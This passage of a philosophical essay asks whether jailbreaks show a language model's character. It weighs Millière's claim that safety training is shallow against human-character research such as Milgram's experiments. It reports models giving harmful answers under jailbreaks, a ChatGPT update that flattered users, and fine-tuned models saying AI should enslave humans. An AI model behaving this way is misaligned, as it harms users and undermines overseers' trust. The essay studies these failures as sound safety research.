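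Millière argues that ordinary language models have no such process. A model's answer depends on which learned tendency the prompt activates most strongly, much as a hurried person relies on a rule of thumb. He calls this kind of training shallow in two senses.

One argument is that training leaves unwanted abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach. Millière cites evidence that training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answers to sensitive requests, and that a little further training can bring harmful behaviour back. More recent work on "unlearning", which aims to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, supports this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather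 than remove it.

This is evidence about capability more than about values. A retired safe-cracker still knows how to open safes, and we don't think less of his reform because of it. Millière himself opposes relying on erasing such knowledge, because it has many good uses and a model may need it to recognise a dangerous request.

The more important sense concerns dispositions. Millière argues that training reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of input. A model that has learned to refuse requests about bombs will probably refuse similar requests about missiles, but what it learned doesn't extend to situations that look very different. Developers can train the model to resist each new attack they find, but then somebody finds another.

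Millière's comparison with people is plausible, but he supports it with psychological research on people and examples from models, and does not test both on the same attacks. People also have the advantage of remembering earlier attempts, which is separate from their ability to deliberate. A clerk who refuses a suspicious caller will be more suspicious when the same voice calls back with a different story, while a chatbot without memory of earlier conversations cannot recognize a repeated attempt.

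### Reasoning models and Millière's replies

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, may still lack the capacity Millière finds missing. When he tried several attacks on DeepSeek's R1, its reasoning sometimes included a safety concern, but it still gave the harmful answer. In another case, its final answer was a refusal, but the reasoning had already included the harmful information. OpenAI's o1 did better than the company's ordinary model GPT-4o on a benchmark of jailbreaks, but 28 percent of attacks on it still succeeded. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

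R1's reasoning seems to confirm the forum post's premise that models know when a request is harmful. But Millière doubts that remarks like "I should check whether this is safe" have much effect on the final answer. If he is right, they are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. They may be a habit that training reinforced, like a shop assistant's saying "mind how you go" to every customer.

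Millière thinks real deliberation requires a model to notice conflicts between norms even in new situations, judge how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflict on principle and act on the result. He doesn't think models gain this ability by becoming skilled at mathematics or programming, and the results of *PropensityBench* suggest the same.

Millière is more hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason explicitly about the company's safety policies before it answers. In o1, this reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. He considers it a promising start, though o1's remaining failures show that it hasn't solved the problem.

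Someone might object that these models fail to notice how absurd an attacker's story is. Millière answers that many successful attacks use believable stories, and that the conflict would remain even if the story were true. He adds that models can readily recognize an odd story as odd when asked directly. This last reply is less convincing, because a person can also know what a scam looks like and fail to recognize one while talking to a scammer, and we would usually say that person was fooled.

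Another objection is that deliberation can't be the answer, because people deliberate and still fall for fraud. Millière replies that people mostly fall for it when they fail to deliberate properly, and that highly trained officials are very hard to trick. He sees no reason to settle for human levels of resistance in a machine, which doesn't get tired or flustered.

Researchers have also tried to block attacks by changing how a network processes harmful content. Millière says that attackers can get around these defences too, and that the defences make models refuse many more harmless requests. He accepts that some attacks, such as strings of meaningless text, would still work on a model that deliberated perfectly, but he thinks a separate filter can catch most of them.

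### Whether the diagnosis still holds

In 2025, Millière called existing training methods a "nonstarter" for preventing misuse. The models he tested are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that jailbreaks have become harder but are still possible. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks as effectively as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report them. In October, the company announced that it had succeeded, after comparing the method with bounties it had run between April and September.

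That work concerned classifiers, separate programs that screen for material about chemical and biological weapons. These filters don't change the model's own dispositions, so low jailbreak success rates against a filtered product can't refute Millière.

Better evidence comes from training that changes the model itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised methods to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained the target model for about half an hour, then used the model's benchmark scores to try to improve the method. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7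 times larger. They also beat methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

Training can therefore have effects beyond the examples it uses, so Millière's claim that such methods are a nonstarter now looks too strong. His more modest claim, that training doesn't reliably prevent jailbreaks, still holds. It is harder to tell whether the best models of late 2026 resist attacks by weighing norms, because their written reasoning has become a poorer guide to how they reach an answer. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could now weigh two norms without writing any of this down, or write reasoning that had little to do with its answer.

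### Character training and narrow contexts

Anthropic tries to train Claude to have a good character, not just a set of refusals. *Claude's Constitution* describes that character using words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", which people normally reserve for one another. If this approach works as intended, Claude should behave well even in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic warns in the document that Claude's behaviour may not always live up to these ideals.

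In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The admission is more telling because he was describing his own company's work. It also extends Millière's diagnosis, which was mainly about training on people's preferences between answers.

Other developers have had similar results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model, between pre-training and post-training, on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in situations similar to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of conversation and agent work, the kind of document made little difference.

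Training can also hide a problem in the situations where developers look for it. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, the researcher Owain Evans discusses models that had become misaligned after training on bad examples. After corrective training, they appeared almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but certain prompts often brought the misalignment back.

But some training does generalise. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a specification for their behaviour, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if their documents discussed different specifications. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour by models acting as agents. So narrow effects are common with current methods, but they may not be inevitable.

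Narrow training makes a jailbreak ambiguous evidence about a model's values. Suppose developers have taught a model to protect people's privacy, and it does so in customer service but not in some unfamiliar setting that an attacker has found. The failure shows that the model lacks a general commitment to privacy, but not that it tends to violate privacy for its own sake.

### Being easily led is itself a trait

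Someone who defends the Assistant as well-meaning but gullible has already attributed a trait to it. Susceptibility is a readiness to be led into many kinds of conduct by suitable input. In people, we call it gullibility, pliability or weakness of will, depending on how it works. It is a disposition in the ordinary sense because it lasts, helps to explain what a person does, and lets us predict what they will do the next time someone tries to persuade them.

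A corrupt clerk wants the robber to have the addresses, whereas a pliable clerk hands them over but would have locked them away just as readily if a police officer had rung first. Similarly, if users can lead a model to write insults about any group they choose, one of those insults is poor evidence that the model is hostile to that group and much better evidence that it is easily led.

A model can also be too eager to please when no one is trying to jailbreak it. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes an April 2025 update after which ChatGPT flattered users extravagantly, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the update before release but learned of the problem from users. The episode shows that a change in training can make a model too eager to please across a wide range of ordinary conversations, as we would expect if eagerness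 to please is a standing disposition. It doesn't show that the updated model was easier to jailbreak, because flattering someone is different from helping them build a weapon.

The objection that anyone will give way to the right pressure, so a successful jailbreak shows nothing special about a model, overlooks differences in how much pressure it takes. A clerk is gullible if he gives in to the first caller with a sad story, but not if it takes a team of experts a month of elaborate deception to persuade him. In the forum debate, one participant cited a theorem by Yotam Wolf and colleagues as proof that if a model has some chance of producing a behaviour, a suitable prompt can make it almost certain, but withdrew that interpretation after rereading the paper. Another pointed out that a secure computer system also has an input that defeats it, the correct password, and that what matters is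 how hard it is to find.

Susceptibility may not always be a defect, because it overlaps with a tendency developers want. They train models to follow instructions, accept corrections and take users at their word about most things. A harmful answer may come from this tendency being applied where it shouldn't be, as Agule thinks the father's punches came from the protectiveness we want fathers to have. A model that resisted all influence couldn't help the landlord with a deposit to return.

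The defect is failing to discriminate between requests. Gardner would judge this failing by the standards of the model's role, as he judges the soldier who panics by the standards of a soldier's. Someone whose job includes keeping secrets should be harder to persuade than someone who hands out leaflets. By that standard, it is acceptable for a model that teaches spelling to be more trusting than one with access to medical records, even if the two have the same weights.

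## The case that there is no settled character to reveal

Calling the Assistant gullible, or its values weak, assumes that it has a character to describe. Some writers deny this and think a language model behaves however each prompt leads it to behave, with no settled character behind the differences. Philosophers have had a similar debate about people. From the late 1990s, Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that human behaviour depends much more on circumstances than on broad traits such as honesty or compassion. Their view is known as situationism, after an earlier movement in psychology.

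### Harman and Doris on broad traits

Harman and Doris doubt that what Doris calls global traits exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) gives temperance as an example. A temperate person eats moderately in restaurants week after week, but also at home and when alone, and she drinks moderately too. Harman and Doris accept that people behave consistently when the same kind of situation recurs, but they deny that most people are consistent across different kinds of situation.

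Situationists argue that if most people had global virtues or vices, careful experiments would find them behaving accordingly in many different situations, and experiments don't find this. Doris (2002) concludes in *Lack of Character* that, put "crudely", people typically lack character. He allows that a few people may be truly virtuous, and that many have local traits, such as being honest in one kind of setting.

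Harman and Doris cite an experiment in which some people found a dime in the coin slot of a public telephone and others didn't. Soon afterwards each had a chance to help pick up some dropped papers, and 88 percent of those who had found a dime helped, compared with 4 percent of the rest. Other researchers had trouble replicating this result, though many studies have found that mood affects helping. The result is a problem for the view that people have a settled trait of compassion, partly because so many failed to help, but also because a compassionate person responds to somebody's need, which finding a dime doesn't change.

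### Milgram's experiments

The most famous evidence for situationism is Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), conducted at Yale. Milgram recruited 40 men for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man had to give another volunteer, really an actor, an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage one step each time on a scale from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the actor pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If a man wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to continue, up to four times and more firmly each time.

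Milgram had described the procedure to 14 psychology students, who predicted on average that 1.2 percent of people would go to the end. In fact 26 of the 40 men did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) brings together the results of all 23 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. When participants only read out the questions and somebody else pulled the lever, 37 of 40 continued to 450 volts. The number was 12 of 40 when participants had to hold the victim's hand on the shock plate, 4 of 40 after two fellow "teachers" had refused, and 1 of 40 when participants could choose the voltage themselves. Across the 21 versions that could be compared, 43.6 percent of participants continued to 450 volts.

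The volunteers' characters probably didn't differ enough from one version to the next to explain these results. But circumstances don't explain everything either. In the first experiment, all 40 men faced the same machine and the same orders, and 14 of them stopped. *The Indispensability of Character* (2001) quotes Harman's suggestion that a person will do pretty much what anyone else would do in exactly the same situation, allowing for random variation. Fourteen refusals seems too many to attribute to random variation, unless the men who stopped would have carried on if Milgram had tested them on another day.

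Harman and Doris also stress how slight the influences on behaviour can be. This is true of the dime, but not of every change Milgram made. In one version, participants had to press a struggling man's hand onto a metal plate, which made it hard to ignore what they were doing to him. In another, little-known version, the victim was the participant's own friend or relative, and 3 of 20 went to the end. Most people would expect that change to matter.

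Researchers who have reexamined Milgram's records disagree about what his participants believed. *The Psychologist* reports that Hollander and Turowetz studied 91 interviews recorded right after the sessions and found that most participants doubted anyone had been seriously harmed. Niemi, Machery and Doris, in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, answer that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that those who obeyed believed it about as much as those who didn't. They also count 20 replications, some closer to the original experiment than others.

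Both findings could be right. The experimenter told participants that the shocks might be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage. A participant could therefore believe he was hurting the victim but doubt that he was injuring him. Part of his excuse would then be a mistake about the harm.

Recordings of Milgram's sessions complicate the usual picture of obedience. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, describes Kaposi and Sumeghy's study of 136 recordings. Participants who went to the end broke the rules of the memory test in 48.4 percent of the shock sequences, most often by reading out the next question while the victim was screaming. Those who eventually quit broke them in 30.6 percent of the sequences they completed. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that the obedient participants were coerced rather than willing, though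 the tapes can't show what they were thinking.

In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure to get high rates of obedience and edited his film to play down resistance. Lönnqvist still accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behavior. Situationists need that finding for their argument, but they can accept it without sharing Milgram's bleak view of human nature.

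### The hurried seminarians

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied 40 seminary students. Each student had to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some would discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious officials have walked past him. The others would discuss careers for seminary graduates. On the way, every student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

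Of the students told that they had a few minutes to spare, 63 percent offered help, compared with 45 percent of those told to go straight over and 10 percent of those told that they were already late. The students' answers to questionnaires about their religious outlook didn't predict who would help.

Of the students on their way to discuss the Good Samaritan, 53 percent helped, compared with 29 percent of those with the other topic. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment is also famous for the supposed irony that the first group were no more likely to help. But with only 40 students, the lack of significance is poor evidence that the topic made no difference. *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), a short blog note, also warns readers not to rely on this finding.

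The effect of hurry is better supported, but Darley and Batson didn't conclude that the hurried students were callous. Some said afterwards that they hadn't seen the situation as one that required a decision. Others arrived looking anxious and seem to have felt torn between helping the man in the doorway and helping the experimenter who was depending on them.

These are familiar excuses. The first group can say they didn't realise the man needed help, and the second that they had to let somebody down. The second excuse is fairly weak, since a late recording matters much less than a man who may be ill. Still, a compassionate person could have either excuse, so walking past doesn't show that a student lacked compassion.

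### What would be left of the character theory

If Harman and Doris are right that most people have no broad virtues or vices, then hardly any act expresses a defect of character, and the character theory excuses nearly everyone for nearly everything. A thief could argue that he took the money because the till was open, not because he is dishonest.

A character theorist could appeal instead to the local traits that Doris accepts. But almost any act expresses some sufficiently narrow trait, so nobody would have an excuse. The same problem arose with the friend who betrayed a secret.

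Milgram's results cause a different problem for Bayles, who asks what we can infer from an act. The psychology students thought that about one person in a hundred would go to 450 volts, so they would have inferred a great deal about a man who did. We now know that many more people do, so we can infer much less about how he differs from his neighbours. On Bayles's account he therefore seems to have an excuse, but it depends on a statistic that nobody knew when he pulled the lever.

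Bayles could reply that a defect can be common. Perhaps most people defer too much to authority, and Milgram found this out. I think this is the right reply for him, but then "too much" can't mean "more than most people".

A standard based on what most people do would excuse every obedient participant. Brandt's test comes close to this standard, since it depends on how an ordinary person of normal resolve would have responded. Gardner's theory handles these cases better because its standard is how much courage or independence we may demand of people, regardless of how much we predict they will show.

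Harman goes further and argues that everyday judgments of character have no warrant, because people are too ready to explain behaviour by traits and overlook the situation. Psychologists call this tendency the fundamental attribution error. Clarke replies in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that the errors found in experiments are widespread in ordinary judgments of people.

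### Averages and if-then profiles

In the 1920s the psychologists Hartshorne and May tested schoolchildren's honesty in many situations. The correlation between any two situations was only about 0.2, so a child who cheated on one test was not much more likely than others to cheat on the next. But averages over many situations can be far more consistent. If every pair of situations has a correlation of *r*, the average over *n* situations correlates with the average over *n* others at

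*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

When *r* is 0.2 and *n* is 25, the result is about 0.86. One test is a poor guide to what a child will do next time, but a child's average over 25 tests predicts their average over another 25 well.

The psychologist William Fleeson found a similar pattern in adults who recorded their own behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. A typical person was outgoing at some times and withdrawn at others, yet people's averages stayed very stable. Milgram, and Darley and Batson, observed each person in a single situation, so their results are compatible with traits that appear as stable averages. *Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the experimental data but argues that the situations did not adequately test anyone's traits.

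Averages are less useful for judging excuses, because an excuse concerns one act. We can know that a woman is honest on the whole without knowing whether today's lie came from a defect in her character.

Walter Mischel's 1968 book helped start situationism in psychology, but he complained that readers took it to mean that people show no consistency. He and Yuichi Shoda proposed that each person has a stable pattern of responses to different situations, which can be written as if-then statements. At a summer camp, Mischel and his colleagues recorded how children behaved when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. One child was unlikely to respond to teasing with verbal aggression, while another was more likely to. A child's behaviour can change from one situation to the next even though the pattern stays the same.

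Whether two situations count as the same depends on how the person sees them. A man may feel criticized at the office and at the bowling alley, and get defensive in both places for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that if-then profiles don't show that most people are virtuous, and quotes a psychologist who thinks the theory merely relabels common sense.

A character theorist may need only common-sense judgments about how people respond to particular pressures. Suppose two clerks open a safe at gunpoint, and one of them would also open it for anyone who shouted. Giving way to a gun need not be a defect of character, while giving way to a shout probably is. Both clerks therefore have an excuse for opening the safe at gunpoint, but the second would probably have none if he opened it because someone shouted. The theorist still has to say which responses are defects,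 but can do so without assuming that anyone is brave or cowardly in every situation.

### No true version of a model

Shanahan and colleagues' 2023 role-play account is an early version of a comparable view about language models. On this view, a chatbot doesn't start a conversation committed to any one character.

The forum post *Stop calling it "jailbreaking" ChatGPT* argues that there is no real model for a jailbreak to release, although the word suggests that the developer has locked one up. The network can produce kind, careful, hateful and dangerous writing because its training text included all of these, and any one prompt brings out only part of that range. Training has made a careful, law-abiding assistant especially easy to get. A user who gets past that assistant sees a different character, which is no more the real model than the assistant is.

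If a model has no settled character, a jailbreak can't reveal one, and neither can the model's good behaviour as a polite assistant.

One commenter agreed that a jailbreak leaves the network unchanged but drew the opposite conclusion. When a researcher got Microsoft's Bing Chat to call the researcher its enemy, the commenter took this as evidence that the system had never been friendly below the surface. The post and the commenter seem to disagree mainly about what counts as a model's character. If character is everything that some prompt could bring out, almost any large model's character is both very good and very bad.

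Later work has made it harder to treat all the characters as equals. According to the persona selection model, post-training favors the Assistant character, and Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by keeping models close to that character. The default character therefore has a lasting basis in the network, even if a user can displace it.

There is also evidence that models' tendencies carry over between tasks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* pushed models from six families towards one end or the other of several propensities, then measured those propensities on one benchmark. The measurements predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. The paper also illustrates how a constant tendency can produce different behaviour. A system with a slight preference for red has to choose the pot with more money. It chooses wrongly when the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, but correctly when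 the blue pot holds $200.

### Two models with the same average

An if-then profile is a middle position between a uniform character and none. For example, two models might each have 100,000 conversations. The first misbehaves in 60 percent of one rare kind of conversation, which makes up 1 percent of the total, and never misbehaves in the rest. The second misbehaves in 0.6 percent of conversations of every kind. Each misbehaves in 600 conversations, so their average rates are equal.

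Their dispositions are quite different. All of the first model's failures occur in 1,000 conversations, in which the second model fails only about six times. If a developer tests both on 500 ordinary conversations, the first is certain to pass, while the second will fail about three times on average and has about a 5 percent chance of not failing at all. If the rare kind of conversation then becomes ten times as common, the first model's overall failure rate rises to 6 percent while the second's stays at 0.6 percent. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* makes the general point that a single score for a propensity depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark.

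People who deny that models have a settled character are right that "good" and "bad" describe the first model poorly. But its pattern of behavior is settled, and a developer who knew the pattern could predict what the model would do. A jailbreak shows one part of such a pattern, how the model behaves in one rare situation, and how much that matters depends on the situation. A model that misbehaves when a user asks for a villain's speech is less worrying than one that misbehaves whenever nobody seems to be checking.

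A profile can also be too detailed. If every prompt counts as its own situation, the profile is only a list of what the model did and can't predict its response to the next prompt. Mischel grouped situations by the features that mattered to the person. Doing the same for a model would require finding out which features of a prompt its behaviour depends on.

### Masks, mimics and a concrete block

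It may still be unclear whether a crafted prompt triggers a disposition or only imitates its effect. Philosophers have met this problem with much simpler dispositions, such as fragility. On the obvious account, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Mark Johnston pointed out that a fragile glass may survive a blow if packing material inside it masks its fragility. David Lewis imagined the reverse, a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish when he hears someone strike it. The dish isn't fragile, but the man mimics fragility by making sure it ends up broken after a blow.

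A filter that blocks a model's harmful answers is like the packing around a fragile glass, because it hides what the model would do without changing the model. Refusal training is harder to classify. Millière claims that training leaves unwanted abilities in place and only makes them harder to reach, which suggests that it is also like packing. But training changes the model's weights, so it may be more like toughening the glass.

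Some crafted prompts are mimics, which make a model appear to have a disposition it lacks. If a user types an insult and gets the model to repeat it, the user supplied the insult. In most of the jailbreaks that worry developers, the user supplies a story and the model supplies the dangerous content, using the same network that produces its other answers, so this seems to be a real disposition. The meaningless strings that researchers find by automated search are an intermediate case, because the model supplies the content but the string may work by disrupting its normal processing.

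In a 2008 article on dispositions and conditionals, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman discuss a case closer to a jailbreak. A sturdy concrete block has one weak spot, and will shatter if it lands on a particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. We wouldn't call the block fragile, even if somebody happened to drop it that way. Manley and Wasserman propose that whether something has a disposition, and to what degree, depends on the proportion of relevant cases in which it would respond. A wine glass would break in many of the ways one might drop it, and the block in very few.

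On this account, a prompt that works only in one exact wording is like the block's weak corner. The model is disposed to give a harmful answer to that prompt, but the answer makes it look as though the model has a much broader disposition to help with harm. If a hundred unrelated stories get the same answer, the broader disposition is probably real. If stories can lead the model into almost any conduct, the disposition is a susceptibility to being led by stories.

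The proportion depends on which cases we count. People search for prompts that make a model behave badly and share what they find, so a prompt that is one in a billion among all possible prompts can become common among those the model receives. A developer who wants to know how the model treats ordinary users should count the prompts those users write, but one worried about attackers should count the prompts attackers are likely to find.

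## When an act done under pressure is evidence of character

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an act indicates a bad disposition. It is the chance that someone with the bad disposition would do the act, divided by the chance that someone with a sound disposition would do it in the same circumstances. If the ratio is 1, the act is no evidence either way.

### The clerk's odds

Suppose that one bank clerk in ten is corrupt, and that an acquaintance quietly asks a clerk to open the safe for him. Nobody threatens anybody. A corrupt clerk would agree nine times in ten and an honest one only once in a hundred, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90. To use the ratio, we express the starting probability as odds and multiply:

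odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 90 gives 10 to 1, so if the clerk opens the safe, the probability that he is corrupt rises to about 91 percent.

If the acquaintance has a gun, corrupt clerks still open the safe nine times in ten, but honest clerks now do so eight times in ten. The ratio of these rates falls to 1.125, so opening the safe raises the probability that this clerk is corrupt only from 10 to about 11 percent. A refusal is also evidence, and we can calculate its strength the same way.

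| What the clerk does | Chance if corrupt | Chance if honest | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the safe, no threat | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 91% |
| Refuses, no threat | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.1% |
| Opens the safe at gunpoint | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Refuses at gunpoint | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.3% |

Refusing at gunpoint is stronger evidence of character than giving in, because a refusal halves the odds that the clerk is corrupt. It would be stronger still if every corrupt clerk gave in at gunpoint. A single refusal would then prove that a clerk was honest, while opening the safe would still raise the probability of corruption only to about 12 percent.

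Pressure can make an act more informative about character. If nobody ever asked the clerks to open the safe, corrupt and honest ones might behave identically for years. A small bribe would separate them, because it would tempt only the corrupt ones. The most informative pressure is strong enough to move people with the bad disposition but too weak to move anyone else.

These figures are invented. In real cases the bottom number is usually the harder one to estimate, and the psychology students' estimate of it for Milgram's participants was far off.

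Bayles thinks of an excuse as a fact that blocks the inference from act to trait, and the calculation makes this a matter of degree. Gardner would reject the calculation as an account of excuses because he thinks acts help to make up a person's character and aren't just evidence of it. But a bank manager deciding whether to keep the clerk needs to predict what he will do next, and she can use the calculation for that whichever view of character is right.

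### How people judge someone who had no choice

Psychologists once expected people to reason in roughly this way. Under the discounting principle, which Harold Kelley proposed in 1972, observers draw conclusions about a person from his behaviour only when they think he was free to do otherwise. The stronger the constraint on him, the more they discount what he did. *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition* (Woolfolk, Doris and Darley, 2005) reviews the experiments that followed. Observers in these experiments often made the fundamental attribution error, ascribing attitudes to people even when it seemed obvious that those people had no choice. Such observers behave as if the bottom number in the likelihood ratio were lower than it is.

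Woolfolk, Doris and Darley studied cases in which someone is forced to do something he already wants to do. In their story, Bill discovers that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers then seize their plane, hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank, and he does. In one version, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and feels no reluctance. In the other, he had decided to forgive Frank and his wife, and is horrified as he shoots.

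The researchers also varied how strongly the hijackers constrained Bill. In the moderate version, troops have surrounded the plane, the three hijackers are distracted, and Bill might be able to resist. In the stronger version, there are eight hijackers, and they will kill Frank, Bill and ten other passengers if Bill refuses. A second experiment added a drug that makes Bill's hand obey the hijackers while he watches. Each student read one version and rated Bill's responsibility for the death from 1 to 7.

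| Constraint on Bill | He wanted to kill Frank | He did not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5.49 | 4.38 |
| High | 4.81 | 3.11 |
| Drug | 3.25 | 2.25 |

The students held Bill less responsible as the constraint grew, as Kelley's principle predicts. But at every level of constraint, they held him more responsible if he had wanted to kill Frank, even when the drug was moving his hand. The samples were small, with 72 students in the first experiment and 48 in the second, so the exact figures are rough. In a third experiment, 48 other students confirmed that Bill seemed less free in each successive version.

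Woolfolk and colleagues connect their result with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's argument that we are responsible for acts we "identify" with. To identify with an act is, roughly, to embrace it and the motives behind it. The corrupt clerk who is glad to see the gun identifies with opening the safe.

The experiments don't show what people infer about character from a constrained act alone. The students had just read what Bill wanted, so they didn't need to infer it from the shooting. The questionnaire included a statement that Bill was a person of good character, but answers to it were only weakly related to the answers about guilt and blame, and the researchers left it out of their scale of blameworthiness. Another problem is that in the version where twelve people, including Frank, would die if Bill refused, many participants may have thought that shooting Frank was right, and so have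 been considering a justification as well as an excuse.

In real cases, we have to infer whether a person wanted to do what he did, and how he did it can be better evidence than the act itself. Suppose one in three corrupt clerks would smile while opening the safe at gunpoint, but only one in a thousand honest clerks would. The smile alone would raise the probability that the clerk is corrupt from 10 to about 97 percent. Bayles can therefore deny the corrupt clerk his excuse if a witness saw him smile.

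### Training a model on one kind of bad act

Researchers can keep a language model's act the same and change only the circumstances. The closest parallel to the problem of excuses comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, to other tasks.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every example answer was code with a security flaw and no warning to the user. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, 20 percent of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50 percent.

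In a control experiment, the researchers used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment depends on the intention the examples seem to show as well as their content.

The contrast fits the persona selection model. A malicious programmer is far more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a hidden flaw into a customer's code, so the likelihood ratio is high. Both would write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, so the ratio is close to 1 and training on those examples does not favor a malicious persona.

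The researchers also compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests, a control that bears on how to interpret jailbreaks. The compliant models showed no comparable malice elsewhere, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. So in models, as in people, giving in to harmful requests is different from being malicious.

There is causal evidence that the broad misbehaviour draws on something already in the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that are shared across four unrelated kinds of bad training data and exist before the training starts. Removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without this training made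 up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open. The paper also notes that measured rates can shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. The contrast between requested and unrequested code is more reliable than any particular percentage, because the same judges scored both.

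### When the circumstances explain the act

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) based a training method on this contrast. They train a model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction once training is over. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but almost always answered new questions in English.

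They then tried the method on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and merely odd tastes in art and music. The same short instruction, which described the assistant as malicious, greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction already makes the bad answers more likely, so training has less to change. In support of this, they found that an instruction worked only if it described the trait. A similarly worded placebo that mentioned writing code but not the flaws had no effect.

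In a further experiment, researchers taught a small model an invented association, that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, telling it each time that it was Bob. This worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals. At least in Bob's case, what the model had learned about the character was enough to explain the answers.

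The likelihood ratio suggests that an instruction should work better the more likely an ordinary model is to give the bad answer when following it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a consistent finding by Wichers and colleagues that prompts which brought out a trait more strongly also protected better against it. However, the paper also found that prompts written to elicit misalignment often failed to elicit any in the original model, perhaps because that model refused harmful requests.

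### What the excuse leaves behind

A model can learn something bad from a bad act even when an instruction explains the act. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the models trained on insecure code requested for teaching purposes. As before, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1 percent. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero both times, so the wording alone wasn't responsible. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

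Inoculation prompting leaves a model with more of the tendency to misbehave. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model separately on five sets of bad advice, each time with an instruction describing the assistant as malicious. The resulting models gave misaligned answers an average of 1.2 percent of the time without an instruction and 48.1 percent of the time with the training instruction restored.

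Some of that 48.1 percent may be plain obedience, since the instruction asks for malice. But Dubiński and colleagues found that innocent instructions, such as one asking for truthfulness, also brought out misalignment in inoculated models, though not in the original model or in one trained on secure code. The inoculated models seem to have learned to misbehave when told to, and now also do so when given instructions that are similar only in form.

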